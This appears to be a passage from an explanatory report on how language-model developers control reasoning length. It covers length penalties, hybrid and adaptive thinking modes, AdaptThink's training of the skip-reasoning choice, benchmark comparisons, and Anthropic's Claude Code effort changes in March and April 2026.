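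Penalizing length early in training doesn't always reduce accuracy. Nohara and colleagues applied ALP from the first step to Qwen3-4B-Base, which had no earlier training in long reasoning, and the best penalized version beat the unpenalized one on the 2024 AIME. But the best penalty strength varied between methods and models, and one ALP run on the R1-distilled model failed completely, then succeeded when they restarted it with the same settings.

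Average accuracy can also hide a loss. Wu, Xu and colleagues applied their recipe to six Qwen3 models and gave each one eight attempts at every 2025 AIME problem. The table shows four of the models.

| Model | Average accuracy | Problems solved at least once in eight attempts | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 13.3% → 24.6% | 26.7% → 36.7% | 14,900 → 8,900 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 75.8% → 76.3% | 90.0% → 86.7% | 20,900 → 16,000 |
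| Qwen3-8B | 65.8% → 67.1% | 86.7% → 83.3% | 17,900 → 12,800 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 60.8% → 60.8% | 83.3% → 76.7% | 6,900 → 5,100 |

The three larger models kept their average accuracy but solved fewer different problems. They lost only one or two of the 30, but this is in the same direction as Nohara and colleagues' finding that longer reasoning makes the most frequent answer right on more problems. A developer who wants one good response would accept this loss to save tokens, but someone who can generate many responses and check them may prefer the original model.

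Compressed reasoning may also be harder for people to read, which matters to anyone who relies on the trace to see how a model reached its answer. In the examples published by Wu, Xu and colleagues, the trained model replaced conversational reasoning with dense mathematical notation.

### What shortening shows about the origin of length

If a penalty halves the length of a model's responses without lowering its accuracy, the finished model evidently didn't need the removed text. The loss function may have inflated the responses, or a habit of checking may have spread from hard problems to easy ones. The long reasoning may also have been useful earlier in training. A model may need to explore at length to discover a method that it can later apply briefly. Aggarwal and Welleck describe L1 this way, as carrying reasoning patterns over from longer chains to shorter ones.

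The starting models were distilled from R1 and learned to write long responses by imitating it, so shortening their responses is weak evidence about why R1-Zero's responses grew during reinforcement learning. Arora and Zanette suggest that this imitation may be one reason length fell even without a penalty, and that their training problems may also have been too easy. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) also reports that, in several small models, reinforcement learning without a length penalty made responses more efficient, and that adding a penalty shortened them further while preserving accuracy.

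Further training can also raise accuracy and so hide a loss caused by the penalty. A penalized model should therefore be as accurate as a copy trained the same way without the penalty, which is a stricter test than matching the model before training. Dynamic Outlier Truncation passes this test, at least for the smallest model, but many headline figures come from comparisons with the starting model only.

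A fall in accuracy is also ambiguous, because the removed tokens may have been useful or the penalty may have destabilized training. Liu, Dong and colleagues argue that instability affected earlier work, and the collapses show that it can happen. In Arora and Zanette's experiment with advantage normalization, the same penalty was harmless or ruinous depending on how the algorithm scaled it.

Training a base model with a length penalty from the first step gives better evidence on whether a model has to reason at length in order to learn. If the penalized model matches an unpenalized copy without ever writing long responses, the long phase was unnecessary. Qwen3-4B-Base exceeded its unpenalized copy this way on the 2024 AIME, but its accuracy on the harder 2025 problems rose almost steadily with response length. For that model, the extra reasoning seems to have been useful only on the 2025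 problems.

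## Letting the model decide how much to think

A length penalty shortens a model's reasoning, but the model still writes a reasoning trace for every question, including those it could answer immediately. Developers have therefore looked for ways to turn reasoning off or down for some requests. The four main arrangements differ in who or what makes that decision.

| Arrangement | Who or what decides | Example |
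|---|---|---|
| Switch | The user turns reasoning on or off | Qwen3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Router | A separate program sends each message to a fast model or a reasoning model | GPT-5 in ChatGPT, at its launch |
| Effort setting | The user picks a level such as low, medium or high | GPT-5.1, gpt-oss |
| Adaptive thinking | The model decides on each request | Recent Claude models |

A switch requires a hybrid model, which can answer with or without a reasoning trace. Qwen3 users, for example, pressed a "Thinking Mode" button on the website or typed a command before the prompt (VentureBeat, 2025). A switch leaves the decision to users, who may not know whether a question needs reasoning. A router decides for them, but before any work on the problem has begun, so it can't adjust when a question turns out to be harder than it looked. A model that decides for itself can extend its reasoning as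 it works. Products often combine these approaches, for example by letting the user set an effort level within which the model allocates its own tokens.

### Why Qwen split its models and later recombined them

In July 2025, three months after Alibaba released Qwen3, its Qwen team wrote on X that "we decided to stop using hybrid thinking mode". It would train separate models for reasoning and for ordinary instructions to get the best quality from each. VentureBeat reported large gains for the first of these, a model that answers without reasoning first. Its LiveCodeBench score, for example, rose from 32.9 to 51.8. It's unclear how much of the gains came from the separation, because the team also had three more months to improve the rest of the training.

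Junyang Lin, formerly of the Qwen team, gives a fuller explanation in the essay *From 'Reasoning' Thinking to 'Agentic' Thinking*. The team had wanted a model that would work out from the prompt how much reasoning to do, but the training data was hard to get right. Customers want an ordinary model to give short, direct, correctly formatted answers to high-volume tasks such as labelling and rewriting, while a reasoning model has to explore alternatives and use many tokens on hard problems. Lin writes that mixing the two kinds of data carelessly makes the reasoning bloated and indecisive, and the ordinary answers less reliable and more expensive. Many commercial customers also wanted only cheap, fast answers for batch jobs, so they gained little from a model that combined both modes.

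Both modes of a hybrid model use the same weights, so habits from one can carry over to the other, much as Wu and colleagues think habits spread from hard questions to easy ones. In *HRBench*, Ning, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran six hybrid models on five sets of mathematics, science and programming problems. With reasoning switched off, the later Qwen3.5-9B still averaged 12,800 tokens per response on the 2025 AIME. That is too long for a plain solution, so the model was probably reasoning in its visible answer or repeating itself. ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B averaged only 915 tokens over all five sets with reasoning off.

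Other developers kept the two modes together. Anthropic presented Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a hybrid, arguing that reasoning should be an integrated capability, and GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 also offer both modes. Qwen itself then returned to hybrids. The model card for Qwen3.5-2B, which the hosting company DeepInfra reproduces in *Qwen3.5 2B*, lists thinking and non-thinking modes, with non-thinking as the default. The split therefore looks like a response to the difficulties of 2025 rather than a lasting rejection of hybrids. Lin does not compare merged and separate training on the same data, so it is unclear how much merging the modes had reduced quality.

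### How AdaptThink trains the choice

A reasoning model can skip its reasoning trace if a program writes the end-of-reasoning marker as the first token of the response. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AdaptThink* with the 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, sampling 16 responses with reasoning and 16 without for each MATH-500 problem. Skipping was about as accurate as reasoning on difficulty levels 1 to 3, and slightly more accurate on level 1. Reasoning notably improved accuracy only on the harder problems.

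Ordinary reinforcement learning can't teach a model to choose between thinking and answering directly, because training needs examples of both and a model trained to reason almost never skips the thinking. Zhang, Lin and colleagues found a way to supply the missing examples.

1. Before training, the original model answers each problem 16 times. The share of right answers becomes the baseline for that problem.
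2. During training, the program samples 16 new responses to each problem in the batch. It starts about half of them with the end-of-reasoning marker and the rest with a word that usually opens a long trace, such as "Alright".
3. The program subtracts the baseline from the usual correctness score of 1 or 0 and adds a small bonus if the response skipped reasoning.
4. The usual clipped update follows. It also acts on the first token, which is where the model chooses between reasoning and skipping.

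After training, the model picks the first token itself. In symbols, the advantage of a response is

$$
A=R-\bar{R}_{\text{ref}}+\delta\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{skipped}]
$$

where *R* is the correctness score, *R̄*<sub>ref</sub> is the baseline and δ is the bonus, set at 0.05. The bonus comes from the goal of skipping as often as possible while remaining at least as accurate as the original model. Zhang, Lin and colleagues turn the accuracy requirement into a term with weight λ, and dividing the whole expression by λ leaves a bonus of δ = 1/λ for skipping.

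Training therefore favours skipping reasoning on a problem when accuracy without it, plus 5 points, is higher than both accuracy with it and the baseline. The table shows three invented problems.

| Problem | Baseline | Right with reasoning | Right without | Average advantage with | Average advantage without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 95% | 93% | 0 | +0.03 |
| Hard | 55% | 60% | 20% | +0.05 | −0.30 |
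| Never solved | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 | +0.05 |

The model learns to skip reasoning on the easy problem and to reason on the hard one. It also learns to skip reasoning on the problem it never solves, because reasoning doesn't increase the reward there. The rule rewards reasoning only where it improves accuracy, so the model doesn't always reason more on harder problems. Skipping reasoning on a problem it never solves saves tokens, but the model also stops practising long attempts that might eventually succeed.

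The bonus is also the same however many tokens the model saves. For the 1.5-billion-parameter R1-distilled model, skipping thinking saves about 700 tokens per problem on GSM8K and about 9,900 on the AIME. At the threshold, skipping loses one right answer in every 20 attempts, and over those 20 attempts it saves about 14,000 tokens on GSM8K and about 198,000 on the AIME. If the bonus were proportional to the tokens saved, the threshold would be the same number of tokens per lost answer on both benchmarks.

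Zhang, Lin and colleagues trained both models on 40,000 mathematics problems. The next table gives accuracy and average response length.

| Model and test | Original, always reasoning | Original, never reasoning | After AdaptThink | Share of responses that skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 79.0%, 978 tokens | 69.8%, 280 | 83.1%, 480 | 86.9% |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 80.6%, 4,887 | 67.2%, 658 | 82.0%, 1,782 | 76.8% |
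| 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 29.4%, 12,073 | 14.0%, 2,190 | 31.0%, 6,679 | 40.4% |
| 7B, GSM8K | 87.9%, 682 | 85.1%, 283 | 91.0%, 309 | 99.6% |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 90.2%, 3,674 | 80.6%, 697 | 92.0%, 1,875 | 76.6% |
| 7B, AIME 2024 | 53.5%, 10,306 | 24.2%, 1,929 | 55.6%, 8,599 | 6.3% |

Both models skipped thinking less often on harder tests. On AIME, the smaller one skipped it in 40 per cent of responses and the larger in 6 per cent. The rule predicts this gap if the smaller model couldn't solve many of those problems in either mode.

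Skipping thinking at random also saves tokens, so it is a useful baseline. The original 7-billion-parameter model would have scored about 83 per cent on MATH-500 if it had skipped thinking on a random 76.6 per cent of responses, whereas AdaptThink scored 92 per cent. Part of the difference comes from better choices about when to think, and part from training having improved the answers themselves.

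The size of the bonus affects how much of the accuracy gain remains. Zhang, Lin and colleagues trained the smaller model with several values of δ and averaged the changes over the three tests.

| Bonus δ | Change in accuracy | Change in length | Responses that skipped, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +5.5 points | −32.8% | 50.0% |
| 0.05 | +2.4 | −53.0% | 76.8% |
| 0.1 | −0.5 | −64.5% | 90.4% |

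The standard version saves many more tokens than the copy trained without a bonus but is about 3 points less accurate. Although that copy was not rewarded for saving tokens, it skipped reasoning on half of MATH-500 and 70 per cent of GSM8K. Rewarding correctness alone was enough to shorten responses once training included short attempts to compare with the long ones.

Plain GRPO, which had no such short attempts, shortened the model's MATH-500 responses only to about 3,500 tokens, mostly by removing those that would have reached the length limit. After that, the responses gradually got longer again. Responses in ordinary runs may therefore grow partly because the model never tries answering directly.

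Supervised training was less successful. Zhang, Lin and colleagues picked the better mode for each training problem and trained the models to imitate correct answers in that mode. Average accuracy fell by 5.1 points for the smaller model and 3.7 for the larger.

The main results warrant some caution. The researchers chose the training step at which accuracy and length looked well balanced. If they judged this on the test sets, the reported figures are too favourable. They also trained only on mathematics, although the models skipped reasoning on about 16 per cent of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, without losing accuracy. Skipping the trace also doesn't always remove the reasoning. When the 7-billion-parameter model skipped it, 4.2 per cent of its answers contained words such as "Wait", compared with 0.9 per cent for the original model on the same questions.

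### Whether models can tell when reasoning will help

Later methods show a similar pattern on problems that people have graded by difficulty. *When2Think* (2026) reports that its model reasoned on about 20 per cent of the easiest MATH-500 problems and on more than 70 per cent of the hardest. The model reasoned on every AIME problem, so its AIME results show how well it controls the length of its reasoning but not whether it chooses well when to reason.

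*Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation* (2026) describes a model that skipped reasoning on up to 77.6 per cent of MATH-500 problems. The model was correct more often when it skipped reasoning than when it reasoned, and the paper presents this as a sign that the model chooses well. But any model that skips reasoning on easy questions would show the same difference, because those questions are more likely to be answered correctly.

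A better test is whether the model reasons on the questions where reasoning would change the result. Ning and colleagues provide some evidence by running the same models with reasoning always on, always off, and under several methods for choosing how much to reason. One method prompts the model to judge a problem's difficulty and keep its reasoning empty or brief if the problem is simple. Another uses the model as a router. It first rates the difficulty in a short reply, and a program then has it solve the problem in the chosen mode. The table gives the results for Qwen3.5-9B without extra training.

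| Test | Always reasons | Never reasons | Prompted to choose | Acts as router |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 85.0% | 86.8% | 85.4% | 85.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 70.0% | 53.3% | 80.0% | 73.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | 54.5% | 53.0% | 63.1% | 52.0% |
| LiveCodeBench | 21.6% | 35.9% | 29.9% | 29.9% |
| Codeforces | 23.5% | 32.8% | 29.5% | 29.2% |
| Average tokens | 16,400 | 5,500 | 12,400 | 14,300 |

On MATH-500, the router sent about 60 per cent of the problems to the mode without reasoning and lost no accuracy. On the two programming tests, the model did better when it never reasoned than with either method of choosing. The router used about as many tokens there as full reasoning did, presumably because the problems looked hard. They were, but reasoning didn't help this model solve them, so judging difficulty correctly led to the wrong choice. Reasoning averaged more than 16,000 tokens on those tests,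 so it may have hurt partly because some responses were unfinished.

Ning and colleagues conclude that prompting the model to choose consistently gives the best trade-off, but their results are mixed across models. Compared with full reasoning, prompting raised average accuracy by about 7 points for both DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi-K2.5. It lowered accuracy by 3.5 points for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B and by 5.2 points for Seed-OSS-36B, though it saved many tokens for both models. These differences are safer to use than the averages themselves, because the average accuracies HRBench prints for Qwen3.5-9B are about 10 points lower than the averages of the model's separate test scores.

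Ning and colleagues also rebuilt 12 published methods and ran them on Qwen3.5-9B. The routing methods, in which they include AdaptThink, saved 18 to 21 per cent of tokens, well below the 40 and 53 per cent that AdaptThink's developers reported. The lower figures aren't a failed replication, because the two studies used different models and HRBench includes science and programming as well as mathematics. But they suggest that savings measured on school mathematics overstate what a developer would get on a wider range of work.

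Choosing a mode by difficulty can also go wrong on questions about what people believe. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested hybrid models, which can either reason first or answer directly, on theory-of-mind tasks, which can ask what one character thinks another believes. The two modes mostly got the same questions right among the simplest ones, but on challenging questions each mode solved some that the other missed. A model that always reasoned on challenging questions would therefore miss some that it could have solved by answering directly.

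Models may also notice that a problem is hard without responding sensibly to it. Earlier research found that, across seven kinds of task, models' reasoning traces tend to be longer on problems that people take longer to answer. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) points out that this doesn't show what a model does once it runs into difficulty, because duration reflects both the problem's difficulty and the solver's persistence. It tested six open-weight reasoning models on three kinds of reasoning task and found that models persist where people disengage. Persistence can be sensible if further search is promising, but the finding agrees with the Countdown experiments by Guan and colleagues, in which models almost never gave up on puzzles they couldn't solve.

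### What OpenAI and Anthropic report

In *Introducing GPT‑5.1 for developers* (2025), OpenAI says it "overhauled" how it trained GPT-5.1 to think, so that the model would use fewer tokens on simple tasks and remain persistent on difficult ones. Its evidence for the reduction is mainly one example, a request for a command that lists the globally installed packages of npm, a tool for managing JavaScript software. At medium effort, GPT-5 used about 250 tokens and 10 seconds, while GPT-5.1 used about 50 tokens and 2 seconds and gave a longer visible answer.

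OpenAI also compared the two models at high effort on nine tests. GPT-5.1 scored higher on five, the same on one and lower on three. On simulated customer service for a shop, the score fell from 81.1 to 77.9 per cent. The comparison gives no token counts, so it doesn't show how much less GPT-5.1 wrote. The announcement also quotes customers who found the model faster or more economical, but OpenAI selected these testimonials.

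OpenAI is more open about the drawbacks in its developer guide, *Using GPT-5.1*. It describes the model as better calibrated to the difficulty of a prompt, but warns that its answers can be too concise to be complete and that it may stop before fully solving a long task. These problems are forms of underthinking, in a model for which OpenAI had set out to reduce overthinking. OpenAI recommends prompting the model to persist. According to the guide, GPT-5.1's effort is set to "none" by default, which prevents it from reasoning, so developers must choose a higher setting before the model can decide how much to think.

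Anthropic has gone further in leaving the decision to the model. Developers could once give Claude a fixed thinking budget in tokens. According to Anthropic's *Effort*, these budgets still work on Claude Opus 4.6 but are due for removal, and Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 no longer support them. Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, whose examples use Claude Opus 5, explains that Claude assesses each request and decides whether to think and how much. It can also think again between tool calls, after seeing the results of a search or program.

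The developer sets an effort level, which Anthropic describes as soft guidance, not a guaranteed token count. At low and medium effort, Claude may skip thinking on simple requests. At high, the default, it almost always thinks, and at the two levels above that it always does. At the default setting, the model therefore mostly decides how long to think and only rarely whether to think. Only the cap on total output is strict, and it covers both the reasoning and the answer, so a model that thinks for too long can leave too few tokens for its answer.

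Anthropic advises developers to reserve the maximum effort level for exceptionally hard problems. It says that for Opus 4.7, this level adds significant cost for relatively small gains in quality on most work, and "can lead to overthinking" on some less demanding tasks. Anthropic also warns that the model can think too little at low and medium effort, because it follows these settings more strictly than its predecessor did. If its reasoning on complex problems is shallow, Anthropic recommends raising the effort.

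Neither of these documents gives accuracy at each level or explains how Anthropic trained Claude to choose. Independent researchers, including Srivastava and colleagues, have measured OpenAI models at several effort levels. Such tests show what happens when a user changes the level, but not whether the model divides its effort well among requests at the same level. Testing that would require running the same requests with reasoning on and off and checking whether the model reasoned on those where it made a difference. Outsiders could attempt this with Claude models that let users turn thinking off, because Anthropic's interface reports how many tokens each response used for thinking.

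### The Claude Code changes of March and April 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes what happened when the company reduced the model's effort in Claude Code, its programming assistant. Claude Code reads and edits a user's files and runs commands. Anthropic traced a month of complaints about it to three separate changes, two of which concern how much text the model writes.

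When Claude Opus 4.6 was added to Claude Code in February, its default effort was high. Some users reported that the model occasionally thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default to medium, which in internal tests had made the model slightly less intelligent but much faster on most tasks. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic added notices and a selector to make the setting easier to change, but most users stayed on medium. On 7 April, Anthropic reversed the decision and set the default to high for most models and extra high for Opus 4.7.

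The change responded to a complaint about occasional very long thinking, but it lowered effort on every request. A better way of deciding when to stop might have shortened only the few excessive traces. The episode also shows a weakness of user-controlled settings, since most people kept the default even when its results were worse than they wanted.

The second change, on 16 April, limited visible text instead of thinking. Opus 4.7 tends to be verbose, which Anthropic says makes it smarter on hard problems but uses more tokens. The company added an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more detail. It had found no harm in several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic later ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the instructions one at a time to measure their effect. On one evaluation, the limit caused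 a 3 per cent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew it on 20 April.

A limit on visible text might affect quality because a model builds on everything it has written, including its notes between tool calls. Anthropic doesn't propose this explanation, and it says the limit reduced quality in combination with other changes to the instructions. The size of the loss is uncertain because Anthropic doesn't name the evaluation or say whether the 3 per cent is relative or in percentage points. The first round of tests missed the loss. If cutting text harms only a minority of hard tasks, an evaluation of mostly ordinary tasks may not detect the harm.

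The first change has even less quantitative evidence behind it. Anthropic published no scores for medium and high effort, so the case that the lower default was a mistake depends mainly on users' stated preferences. The third change, a software bug, makes those reports harder to interpret. From 26 March to 10 April, the bug repeatedly deleted Claude's earlier reasoning from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, so the model lost track of why it had made its choices. The bug included no instruction to think less, so it is not evidence about the effect of lower effort. It may have caused some complaints from late March and early April, but not those made soon after 4 March, before it existed.
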